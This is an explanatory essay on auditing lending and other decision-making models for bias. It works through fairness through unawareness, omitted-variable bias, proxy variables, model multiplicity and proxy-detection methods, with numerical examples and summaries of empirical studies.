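# Auditing machine learning models for bias: what removing protected attributes, testing, probing and documentation can and cannot show

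## What a bias audit is asked to show

A bias audit investigates whether a decision-making system treats some groups of people unfairly. The members of each group usually share a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law or ethics restricts treating people differently. In American lending, these attributes are set out in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its clause on *Authority, scope and purpose* (2011) lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights.

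Many audits now concern machine learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from past data. Organisations often try to make such a model fair by deleting the protected attribute from the data it receives, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. A model that doesn't receive the attribute is called blind, and one that does is called aware. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* describes deletion as the most basic fairness intervention. One of the uses it lists is giving regulators a record of which attributes an organisation has excluded.

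Banning the use of protected characteristics made sense when people made lending decisions. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, credit managers relied on judgement and intuition, and women typically had to provide a male co-signer, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Coots, Bartlett and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) that the ban was a natural remedy while individual loan officers had that discretion. At the lender they studied, software approves and prices every loan without human intervention.

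### A lender's model

Suppose an online lender has records of 100,000 past personal loans. Each record contains inputs, such as the borrower's income, debts and missed payments, and an outcome, either repayment or default. A training algorithm starts with a rough rule for predicting default, then repeatedly compares the rule's predictions with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the rule to reduce the errors. The finished model uses a new applicant's inputs to estimate their probability of default. The lender refuses applicants above some cutoff and charges the rest an interest rate that rises with predicted risk. Gillis (2022) simulated such a lender in *The Input Fallacy*, using mortgage applications from a Boston Federal Reserve dataset and simulated defaults.

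People make choices at each step. They pick the outcome for the model to predict, a choice that *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) treats as a key input to training. The records also depend on what gets reported. Payday lenders, for example, do not typically report loans that borrowers pay off, while credit reports frequently contain the unpaid ones, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services. A borrower who repaid five payday loans may therefore have no credit record of doing so. Training carries into the model both inaccurate measurements and accurate measurements of an unequal world, a distinction Gillis draws. An example of the second kind is the lower income of a woman whose employer underpaid her.

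A simple scorecard adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, so anyone who has it can see what each input contributed. Modern lending models are much harder to read because they often rely on thousands of proprietary inputs, as Coots and colleagues note, and the inputs interact. A recent change of job might raise the predicted risk of an applicant with small savings but make no difference for one with large savings. A model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 possible pairs of inputs and about 166 million possible triples. Researchers call such a model opaque because even a person who has all its code and numbers cannot explain its scores in a few rules. The law review article *Big Data and Discrimination* concludes that these limits on interpretation make existing discrimination law harder to apply. Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because a lender can hide even a simple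 rule.

### Auditors and their access

An auditor may be a team inside the company, a regulator, an outside researcher or a hired firm. For automated hiring tools, *The Rules of the City of New York* require an "independent auditor" to be capable of impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who helped to develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a material financial interest in either.

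Auditors also differ in what they can examine. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it processes a case. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Internal teams may have full access, while outside researchers often have only black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes most current audit methods as black-box.

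Audits do not always fit these categories. Coots and colleagues obtained every input that a large American online lending platform used, along with loan terms and repayments, but the platform withheld the risk score.

### Treatment, impact and the basic measures

American law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination in lending. One, disparate treatment, is the intentional use of a protected attribute in a decision, such as a policy of giving women lower credit limits. A model that prices loans partly by sex would count as disparate treatment even if using sex made its predictions more accurate.

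Disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral produces worse outcomes for a protected group without adequate justification. A plaintiff suing a lender must identify a practice that causes a statistically significant disparity, and the lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate aim. Coots and colleagues report that courts have accepted only one such aim in lending, which is assessing creditworthiness. However, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page for *12 CFR Part 1002* now takes the position that the credit statute does not provide for disparate-impact liability.

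To illustrate statistical measures of disparity, suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. The invented figures below include whether the refused applicants would have repaid a loan, which no real lender knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 570 | 400 |
| Approved, defaults | 30 | 20 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 330 | 450 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 70 | 130 |

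The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the good outcome. In group A, 600 of 1,000 people get it, a rate of 60%, and in group B, 420 of 1,000 do, a rate of 42%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 for group B. New York City uses the same two definitions for hiring tools. A ratio of 1 means the selection rates are equal, which does not guarantee fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives examples in which the rates match but individuals are still treated in blatantly unfair ways. For example, a lender could approve 60% of each group but pass over better-qualified applicants in one of them.

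A false positive here is an applicant who would have repaid but whom the lender refuses because the model flags them as a likely defaulter. The false positive rate is 37% in group A (330 of 900 good borrowers) and 53% in group B (450 of 850). A lender cannot compute these rates directly from its own files because, as Gillis notes, it observes default only among people who received a loan.

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual rates in every group. For example, about 20% of the men and 20% of the women with a predicted default risk of 20% should default. A model can look accurate overall and fail this test. Suppose 500 men and 500 women each have a predicted risk of 10%, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women default. The total is 100 in 1,000, as predicted, but the rate is 12% for men and 8% for women. If the interest rate is based on the prediction, the women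 are charged for more risk than they pose. An audit that counted only approvals would miss this, and *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) makes a similar criticism of audits that examine only decisions made at a cutoff.

### Four claims about one model

When a lender calls its model unbiased, it may be making any of four claims:

- The input claim: the model does not receive the protected attribute.
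- The dependence claim: the model's decisions do not depend on the attribute or on anything that stands in for it.
- The outcome claim: results do not differ unjustifiably between groups.
- The reasons claim: someone knows why the model decides as it does.

Suppose the lender deletes sex from its records before training. The input claim is now true, and the lender can prove it by producing the list of inputs. But the list includes the shops where applicants spend money, and the model assigns a higher risk to a pattern of purchases that is common among women and rare among men. The purchases act as a proxy, an input or combination of inputs that carries information about the protected attribute, so the dependence claim is false. The outcome claim is false too, because women with that pattern repay as reliably as other applicants on similar incomes but pay more for their loans. The model combines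 a thousand inputs, and if a woman complains, the lender's staff can tell her that her score was low but not why.

Data from an actual lender show the same gap between inputs and outcomes. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) trained several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe and excluded sensitive attributes from the baseline versions. A simple, interpretable model still gave a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup an impact ratio of 0.67. With a neural network, which predicted default more accurately, the ratio fell to 0.58. An impact ratio cannot by itself refute the outcome claim, since groups may differ in creditworthiness. But among creditworthy applicants, the simple model's acceptance rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the subgroup, and a difference in repayment rates does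 not by itself explain such a gap.

Coots and colleagues tested the outcome claim by asking whether loans to different groups were equally profitable. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk accurately, no group's loans should earn it much more than another's. Among 79,251 loans from 2019, loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Women therefore paid too much relative to their actual risk, and Black borrowers paid too little.

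To find out why, the researchers trained their own blind model on the platform's inputs. It overestimated default among women and underestimated it among Black borrowers. Their model was a reconstruction, and they had to infer race and sex from names and other data, since lenders may not collect them for such loans. But the platform's own prices showed the same pattern. At any given interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers.

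This failure can occur without a proxy. A blind model gives the same score to a man and a woman whose inputs match. If women with those inputs default less often than men, perhaps because of something the lender never measures, the shared score will overstate the women's risk. Including a proxy for sex could even reduce the error. The dependence claim and the outcome claim therefore need separate tests, and a lender that makes one true may make the other false. The reasons claim also needs its own evidence, because Coots and colleagues could measure the miscalibration but could not determine its cause.

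People also make the opposite mistake of treating a missing explanation as proof of bias. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. He blamed a "black box" algorithm, and customer service could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services then analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, gave the department the factors behind each decision that had drawn a complaint to it. The department found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency towards customers.

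### Knowing the inputs and knowing their use

A lender can disclose the data its model uses while revealing little about how the model uses it. The Apple Card website now lists the kinds of data used to set credit terms, including utility payment histories, disposable income and credit reports. An applicant cannot tell from this list how much one missed payment counts, or whether it counts equally for everyone.

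European data protection law makes this distinction explicitly. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to understand both which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how it had used them. The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because a person could not understand the decision from it.

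Even a good explanation of each decision does not settle the claim about outcomes. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* notes that a model's predictions may be explainable while its fairness is opaque. For example, a lender might correctly tell every refused applicant that a short credit history lowered their score, but these explanations would not show whether short histories predict default equally well for women and men. Someone would have to compare the groups to find out.

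## What happens when the protected attribute is deleted

When a lender deletes a protected attribute and retrains its model, the training algorithm computes new weights for the remaining inputs. If one of those inputs is more common in one group than in another, its new weight absorbs part of the deleted attribute's effect. A short calculation shows how much for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

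### How the remaining weights change

Suppose a borrower's risk, y, depends on one ordinary input, x, and on the protected attribute, a:

y = βx + γa

The weight β is the difference in risk per unit of x among people in the same group, and γ is the difference in risk between the groups among people with the same x. Neither has to be a causal effect. Gillis points out that race may predict default only because it correlates with something the lender cannot observe, such as wealth.

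The input x usually carries some information about a. The best straight-line prediction of a from x has a slope, δ, and a constant, c, and misses by an amount e:

a = c + δx + e

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

y = γc + (β + γδ)x + γe

A model that receives only x cannot predict e, so training gives x a weight of β + γδ instead of β. Statisticians call the extra γδ omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the groups have the same risk at every value of x (γ = 0), or if x is unrelated to group membership (δ = 0).

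### A worked example

A hypothetical lender measures risk as the expected loss, in dollars, on every $100 it lends, and charges each borrower that amount. Its borrowers come from two groups of equal size, A and B. In group A 20% of people rent their homes, and in group B 80% do; the rest own them. The true risk is y = 2x + 3a, where x is 1 for renters and 0 for owners, and a is 1 for group B and 0 for group A.

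Group B makes up 80% of renters and 20% of owners, so the slope δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When the lender deletes the attribute a, the weight on renting rises from 2 to 2 + (3 × 0.6) = 3.8. With the blind model, the lender charges every owner $0.60, the average loss on owners, and every renter $4.40.

| Borrower | Share of all borrowers | Aware model's charge (the true expected loss) | Blind model's charge | Change |
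|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, rents | 40% | $5.00 | $4.40 | −$0.60 |
| Group B, owns | 10% | $3.00 | $0.60 | −$2.40 |
| Group A, rents | 10% | $2.00 | $4.40 | +$2.40 |
| Group A, owns | 40% | $0.00 | $0.60 | +$0.60 |

Deleting the attribute lowers the charge for everyone in group B, especially homeowners, and raises it for everyone in group A. Group A's renters now pay more than twice their expected loss, because the only characteristic still recorded for them is that they rent, and most renters belong to group B. The lender's average charge stays at $2.50.

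Under the aware model, group B pays $4.60 on average and group A pays $0.40, a gap of $4.20. Under the blind model, the averages are $3.64 and $1.36, a gap of $2.28. Renting's own effect is $1.20 of this (2 × 0.6). The other $1.08 (1.8 × 0.6) comes from the deleted attribute, for which renting serves as a proxy. The lender can truthfully say that its model does not receive group membership, yet renters pay an extra $1.80 only because they mostly belong to group B.

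The same arithmetic works for a linear model with many inputs. Let R² be the share of the variation in the attribute that the remaining inputs together predict. Deleting the attribute then leaves a fraction R² of its direct effect in the gap between the groups. In the example, R² is 0.36, so $1.08 of the $3 effect remains. If the inputs predicted the attribute perfectly, R² would be 1 and deletion would change nothing.

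### Training with the attribute, then averaging it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove the $1.08. The lender trains the model with the attribute included, so that renting gets its proper weight of 2. When making decisions, the lender replaces each person's actual value of the attribute with the average, which is 0.5 here. The charge becomes 2x + 1.5, or $3.50 for renters and $1.50 for owners. The gap between the groups falls to $1.20, all due to renting's own effect.

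Accuracy falls because the blind model already makes the most accurate linear prediction possible from renting alone. The table compares four models by mean squared error, the average squared difference between each charge and the true expected loss.

| Model | Gap between groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | $4.20 | 0 |
| Blind | $2.28 | 1.44 |
| Trained with the attribute, then averaged | $1.20 | 2.25 |
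| Uses neither the attribute nor renting | $0 | 5.05 |

The last row shows what happens if a regulator also bans the suspicious input. Pope and Sydnor were comparing their method with such a ban when they described it as preserving accuracy. They discuss contentious inputs such as zip codes and credit scores, and they illustrate the method with data from an American system that profiles unemployed workers.

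Averaging may still break rules against using the attribute. Two people who differ only in their group receive the same charge, but the lender needed everyone's group membership to set the weight on renting. Regulation B bars lenders from taking a prohibited characteristic into account in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, and a court could read "any system" to include training. A lender that is not allowed to collect race or sex would also have to infer them before training the model.

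Criminal courts face a similar problem with algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Dobbie and Yang (2020), in *Equal Protection under Algorithms*, describe a legal consensus that using race in such predictions is potentially unconstitutional, and note that all the commonly used algorithms exclude it. They propose two alternatives. As Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* explains, the first uses race to estimate the weights but leaves out each defendant's race when a decision is made. The second, which they call "minorities-as-whites", learns its weights from white defendants and applies them to everyone. Training the invented lender's model only on group A would likewise give renting a weight of 2 and produce a gap of $1.20.

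Dobbie and Yang argue that their methods respect equal protection better than ordinary race-blind algorithms, because race no longer affects anyone's prediction through other inputs. This argument depends on judging a model by what it does to individuals, so a court that objects to any use of racial data in building the model could reject the argument.

### When deletion narrows the gap

In the worked example, deletion almost halved the gap but reduced accuracy somewhat. Real models often lose very little accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained the same models with and without the protected attribute on two American census datasets, the larger with about 3.2 million records, and one Swiss dataset of unemployed people. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes,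 and boosted decision trees, which combine hundreds of small sets of rules.

Deleting the protected attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1% and occasionally raised it. The difference in selection rates between groups shrank by between 15% and 80%. In the census data, the reduction was generally smaller for race, at around 20%, than for sex.

Part of the explanation is that logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, as a linear model does, but then converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a fixed penalty for belonging to a group matters most to people near a 50% cutoff. In Höltgen and Oliver's example, a penalty that lowers one person's probability from 95% to 90% lowers another's from about 68% to 50%. A modest average difference between groups can therefore produce a large difference in decisions.

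In one study, a model used education to predict whether people in New York census records earned at least $50,000 a year. When the model also received sex, it predicted the higher income for men with at least an associate's degree and women with at least a master's. It selected 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. Without sex, the model applied the same standard to both and selected 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, since more of the women had advanced degrees. Accuracy was 70.0% with sex and 69.9% without it. Near the cutoff, where the probabilities mattered most, the model with sex overestimated men's chances of earning the higher income and underestimated women's.

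Höltgen and Oliver also examined a system that Austria's public employment service developed to decide who should get job training. It sorts unemployed people into groups with a low, medium or high risk of staying unemployed, and offers the costly training only to the medium group. The published model subtracts points for being a woman and, for women only, further points for caring for relatives or children. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group. Defenders said it followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". Legal and political disputes have kept it out of use.

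Without access to the Austrian data, Höltgen and Oliver built a similar system from the records of 69,372 people in Switzerland. Their models predicted each person's chance of working for at least six of the next 24 months, and placed anyone below 25% in the high-risk group. The table shows how many people lost access to training. Its last column gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who found work above a random person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

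| Model | Men in high-risk group | Women in high-risk group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, blind | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees, blind | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, deleting gender cut the difference between women and men from 4.4 to 1.6 percentage points and barely affected the ranking. This weakens the defence that a system needs gender to reflect people's real chances of finding work. The result doesn't show whether the gender-blind policy would help more people find work, because that depends on who benefits from training. Höltgen and Oliver criticise the Austrian system for assuming, without causal evidence, that medium-risk people benefit most.

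### When deletion does little, or widens the gap

Deleting a protected attribute barely changes a model's predictions if the attribute adds no predictive information to the other inputs. *Big Data and Discrimination*, by Gillis and Spiess, illustrates this with simulated mortgage defaults. Differences in predicted risk between White, Black and Hispanic applicants hardly changed when the model no longer used race. But Gillis and Spiess had built the simulation so that race had no direct effect on default, so the differences came from other inputs, such as income.

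In her later version of the simulation, Gillis trained a model on 2,000 borrowers with more than 40 variables each and applied it to another 2,000. Even without race as an input, the model predicted a higher median risk for minority applicants than for White applicants. When she also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap shrank but persisted. It shrank partly because a model with fewer inputs makes everyone's predictions more alike.

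Gillis could also use the remaining variables to predict two attributes a lender might delete, marital status (AUC 0.90) and whether a borrower was older than the local median (AUC 0.84). Many inputs can together predict an attribute even when none does so alone. As they predict it more accurately, R² approaches 1 and deleting the attribute achieves less.

Deletion can also widen a gap when the remaining features make a group look riskier than it is. Suppose the invented lender's true risk were y = 2x − a, so that members of group B were safer than members of group A with the same housing. An aware model would produce a gap of $0.20, with group B paying more, since its lower risk would offset most of the effect of renting. Without the attribute, the weight on renting would fall to 1.4, but the gap would grow to $0.84 because the model could no longer adjust for group B's lower risk.

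Gillis describes a realistic case in which ability is equally common in every racial group and able people default less. The lender cannot observe ability, so it uses college attendance as a proxy. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, many able people from minorities will not have attended, so not attending is weaker evidence of low ability for them than for White applicants. A model that is blind to race has to interpret college attendance in the same way for everyone. In Gillis's simulation, the blind model predicted a higher risk of default for minority borrowers than for White borrowers, while a model that included race predicted more similar risks for the two groups.

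Gillis simulated the defaults, so her results cannot show how often this happens in actual lending, but they do show that knowing the attribute was deleted is not enough to infer the direction of the effect. She adds that including the attribute is unlikely to narrow the gap when the attribute is directly related to default.

### One lender, two opposite errors

Coots and colleagues audited one fintech lender and found that it charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. In the notation above, γ was negative for women and positive for Black borrowers. Leaving out sex and race moved both groups' predictions towards those of other people with similar inputs.

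Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for why loans to women earned more than loans to men, and why loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other groups. One was that the lender demanded higher returns on riskier loans, but it had set some of its highest target returns for men and Black borrowers, the groups whose loans earned less. Another was that men and Black borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only cheap offers. To test this, they used a second set of 125,345 applications to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and found the same pattern.

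They then trained an aware model, using their estimates of race and sex. Its predictions matched the observed default rates in every group. Its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the blind model, so a lender that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen almost no reason to prefer it. But switching to it would have raised approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by 3 points for Black applicants. It would also have raised average interest rates by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

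These results seem to contradict Höltgen and Oliver's finding that blind models are fairer, mostly because the two studies measured different things. Höltgen and Oliver compared selection rates, whereas Coots and colleagues compared prices with actual risk. Both verdicts are correct for the invented lender, because deletion narrows the gap from $4.20 to $2.28 but also makes every borrower's charge wrong. An organisation that reports only one of these measures can make the same deletion look like a success or a failure.

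### Whether a model should be blind

The best argument for blindness is that an aware model can treat identical individuals differently because of their group. The invented lender's aware model charges a homeowner in group B $3.00 and an identical homeowner in group A nothing. The prices are accurate on average, but they differ only because of how other people in each group behave. Starr writes in *Statistical Discrimination* (2023) that the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let generalisations of this kind justify discrimination against individuals. She also objects to medical algorithms that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. Credit law also does not let generalisations about groups justify pricing by sex.

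Deletion of the protected attribute is also easy to verify. A company that keeps a record of its model's inputs can prove that race was not among them, as Gillis acknowledges despite her criticism of the policy. A loan officer who has met an applicant has no similar way to prove that the applicant's race played no part in the decision.

Höltgen and Oliver think an organisation that wants to use a protected attribute should explain clearly why it needs to, because blind models are often nearly as accurate. The organisation would have to compare models with and without the attribute and show what it adds, rather than appeal to accuracy in general.

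The argument against blindness is that it can seriously harm people while achieving only formal equality. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied treated women as riskier than they were, and the obvious fix was illegal. Blindness also does not ensure that group membership stops mattering, as the renters who pay an extra $1.80 show. An article by Kleinberg and colleagues, quoted in *Big Data and Discrimination*, concludes that blinding an algorithm to race "inadvertently detracts from fairness" under a wide range of definitions.

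Whether to leave out a protected attribute depends on the case. The argument for leaving it out is strong if the attribute adds little accuracy and mainly excludes more of a disadvantaged group, as in the employment example. It is much weaker if the blind model overcharges that group. Höltgen and Oliver themselves warn against excluding attributes by default, particularly in some medical settings, and recommend testing models with and without the attribute where possible. An organisation needs the attribute for at least some people to run that test, so if it deletes the attribute from every record, it can't compare the two models to check whether the deletion was justified.

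### Many models with similar accuracy

Aware and blind models are only two of the options. Many different models can predict an outcome about equally well while making different decisions about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. For example, Gillis and Spiess trained the same type of model on ten samples from one simulated population. The models selected noticeably different sets of variables, yet their predictions were distributed across racial groups in similar ways. In other cases, the models also differ in fairness.

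Much of this freedom comes from people near the cutoff. Suppose an employer's model selects applicants who have at least a 50% chance of doing well in a job. Rejecting applicants with a 48% chance is the right decision 52% of the time, so selecting them instead would lower the model's accuracy for that group by 4 percentage points. If they made up 10% of applicants, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points. If they were also all women, and women were half of the applicants, women's selection rate would rise by 20 points.

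This matters in American discrimination law because an employer may be able to justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group, but not if another practice would serve the same legitimate purpose with less harm. A fairer model with similar accuracy could be such a "less discriminatory alternative." This concept is central to employment cases, but it matters less in lending if regulators follow the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's current view that the credit statute does not cover disparate impact.

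Finding a fairer model that performs as well on new data proves that one exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that none does. A company with 30 optional inputs could train a model on more than a billion different combinations of them, even before changing the type of model or its settings. Testing 10,000 combinations would cover about one in 100,000. The search might also miss models that use information the company has never collected. Gillis gives the example of rent payments, which are more common among minorities than mortgage payments but are often left out of credit scores.

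Höltgen and Oliver's census results show that an auditor who tries only one way of removing a protected attribute can underestimate how much fairer a model could be. Their logistic regression for income included sex and gave a large penalty for being a woman. They calculated that setting this weight to zero, without changing the others, would reduce the gap in selection rates by about 64%. They describe this figure as a lower bound on what is achievable, because the other weights had been fitted alongside the penalty. When they retrained the model without sex, the gap fell by about 80%.

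To rule out a better model, a company needs an upper limit on what any model could achieve. Höltgen and Oliver derive one by reversing the decisions closest to the cutoff first, since those reduce accuracy the least. Suppose every applicant's true probability lies at least 20 percentage points from a 50% cutoff. Reversing a decision then lowers expected accuracy for that person by at least 40 points. A model with overall accuracy half a percentage point below the maximum can therefore differ from the most accurate model on at most 1.25% of decisions. With two equal groups, the gap in selection rates can move by at most 2.5 points. If the existing gap were 15 points, the company could show that no model with the same inputs would come close to removing it without losing more than half a point of accuracy.

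The calculation requires the true probability for each combination of inputs, which a lender with thousands of inputs can only estimate. In practice, the dispute is therefore likely to depend on who has to search for a fairer model and what data they have. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* argues that plaintiffs are in the best position to propose alternatives, as long as they can get data for testing. Without that data, a plaintiff may fail to produce a fairer model even if one exists, because the company has kept the data secret.

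## How models recover a deleted attribute from other data

A model can recover a deleted attribute if the remaining data contain the same information in another form. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding, and describe a decision-maker replacing an explicit test for membership of a protected group with a different test that is equivalent in practice. A training algorithm can find such a substitute without anyone looking for it or knowing that the two tests are equivalent.

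### From one strong proxy to many weak ones

Redlining is the refusal of financial services to particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. It is a well-known case of redundant encoding with a single proxy, the neighbourhood. It can exclude a group disproportionately even where the group is a minority of the neighbourhood. If a tenth of a city lives in one district, and a group makes up 10% of the city but 30% of that district, a lender that refuses the whole district excludes 30% of the group and about 8% of everyone else.

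An auditor reading a list of inputs will probably notice a postcode, but information spread over months or years of online activity is much harder to notice. Dwork and colleagues think group membership may be "embedded holographically" in such activity. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay. They cite an informal study that predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends.

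Many weak proxies together can reveal a deleted attribute because each one shifts the odds a little. Suppose women are 1.5 times as likely as men to buy each of ten products, and the purchases are otherwise unrelated. If half of all customers are women, someone who buys one of the products has a 60% chance of being a woman. For someone who buys all ten, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, a 98% chance. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

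### Two inputs that reveal nothing separately

Some inputs predict an attribute only in combination. Suppose a lender's records contain two yes-or-no inputs, u and v. Each equals 1 for half of all people, and knowing one does not help to predict the other. The protected attribute, a, equals 1 for 90% of people whose u and v differ and for 10% of people whose u and v match. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are:

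| u | v | People with a = 1 | People with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 225 |
| 0 | 1 | 225 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 225 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 225 |

Of the 500 people with u = 1, 250 have a = 1, and the same is true of the 500 people with u = 0. Someone who knows only u therefore has no better than a 50% chance of guessing the attribute correctly, and the same goes for someone who knows only v. But someone who knows both, and guesses a = 1 when u and v differ and a = 0 when they match, is right for 900 of the 1,000 people.

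An auditor who screened the inputs one at a time would find no correlation between either of them and the attribute, and would approve both. A linear model could not recover the attribute either, because it gives u a single weight, but u = 1 makes a = 1 more likely when v is 0 and less likely when v is 1. A decision tree can split people by u and then split each half by v, which produces the four rows of the table. A neural network can calculate u + v − 2 × max(0, u + v − 1), which equals 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.

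A lender trains its model to predict default, not the attribute, but the model may still learn the combination of u and v. Suppose 20% of people with a = 1 default and 10% of people with a = 0 do, and u and v have no other connection to default. The default rate is then 19% among people whose u and v differ and 11% among the rest. Once the lender deletes the attribute, the model can predict default better by giving weight to whether u and v differ, just as the invented lender's blind model gave extra weight to renting.

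*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives a more realistic example. The language someone speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better if the model also has their country of residence. Speaking Portuguese at home is ordinary in Portugal, but in Norway it is unusual and suggests that the speaker is an immigrant.

Whether a proxy matters also depends on the type of model. If the attribute equals the product of two inputs, a linear model will reconstruct it poorly, while a model that can multiply inputs will reconstruct it exactly. Tschantz adds that a more powerful model doesn't necessarily rely more on any particular proxy. If a third input were a noisy copy of the product, the linear model might use it, while the more powerful model might use the exact product instead. An organisation that changes its type of model therefore has to check for proxies again,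 even if the inputs stay the same.

### Measuring how well the inputs predict the attribute

An auditor can test whether the remaining inputs in combination reveal a protected attribute by training a second model to predict the attribute from all of them, then checking its predictions on people who weren't in the training data. Gillis did this for borrowers' marital status. The auditor needs to know the attribute for at least some people.

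If an auditor's model can predict the deleted attribute from the remaining data, the attribute is recoverable. Failure to predict it is weaker evidence that it is not recoverable, because the model may be too simple to find the relationship. A linear model, for example, would do no better than chance with u and v. The auditor's model should therefore be at least as flexible as the one under audit.

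A single score for the whole population can also hide a small number of people whose group the data reveal almost perfectly. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such cases. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The test divides the values of an input into regions, finds the region with the highest share of group members, and flags the input if that share reaches a threshold, T:

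T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population. B, the Bayes factor, is how many times more likely a group member is than a non-member to fall in the region. If a lender sets B at 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of the population. Sharma fixes B because a single threshold for every group would be much harder to reach for small groups. A 95% threshold requires a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

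In one of Sharma's simulations, only 1% of people had a particular characteristic, and about 92% of them belonged to the protected group. The characteristic's AUC for predicting group membership was 0.51, barely above chance, because it provided almost no information about the other 99%, but the new test flagged the characteristic easily.

However, the test would approve both u and v, because the share of people with a = 1 is 50% at every value of either input. Sharma acknowledges that the method covers only single inputs and leaves combinations to audits that compare outcomes between groups. The lender also chooses B, so two lenders could run the same test on the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

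### Checking whether the model uses the proxy

The inputs may predict the attribute perfectly without the lender's model using that information. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) therefore count something as proxy use only if some calculation inside the model is strongly associated with the attribute and changing the result of that calculation can change the decision.

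They illustrate this with a bank that receives applications from two mostly white and two mostly Black postcodes. If the bank accepts only people from the white postcodes, it uses postcode as a proxy for race. If it accepts only people from one white and one Black postcode, it still uses postcode and could have inferred race from it, but its decisions are unrelated to race.

A third version of the bank discriminates in a way that comparing selection rates doesn't reveal. It also knows how interested each applicant is in the loan, which is unrelated to race. It accepts the keen applicants in white postcodes, but in Black postcodes it rejects them and accepts only the unenthusiastic ones, who are less likely to take up the offer. If half of the applicants in each postcode are keen, the selection rate is 50% for both groups and the impact ratio is 1.

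Datta and colleagues detect this by examining the model's code. Their algorithm breaks the model into parts and gives each part two scores:

- Association runs from 0, for a part unrelated to the attribute, to 1, for a part that predicts the attribute perfectly and that the attribute predicts perfectly in return.
- Influence is the probability that the decision would change if the part's result were swapped for that of a randomly chosen person.

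If postcode reveals race perfectly and the two groups are the same size, the check in the third bank's model for a Black postcode has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5. Imperfect proxies score much lower on association. For example, the check for whether u and v differ matches the attribute 90% of the time but has an association of only 0.36.

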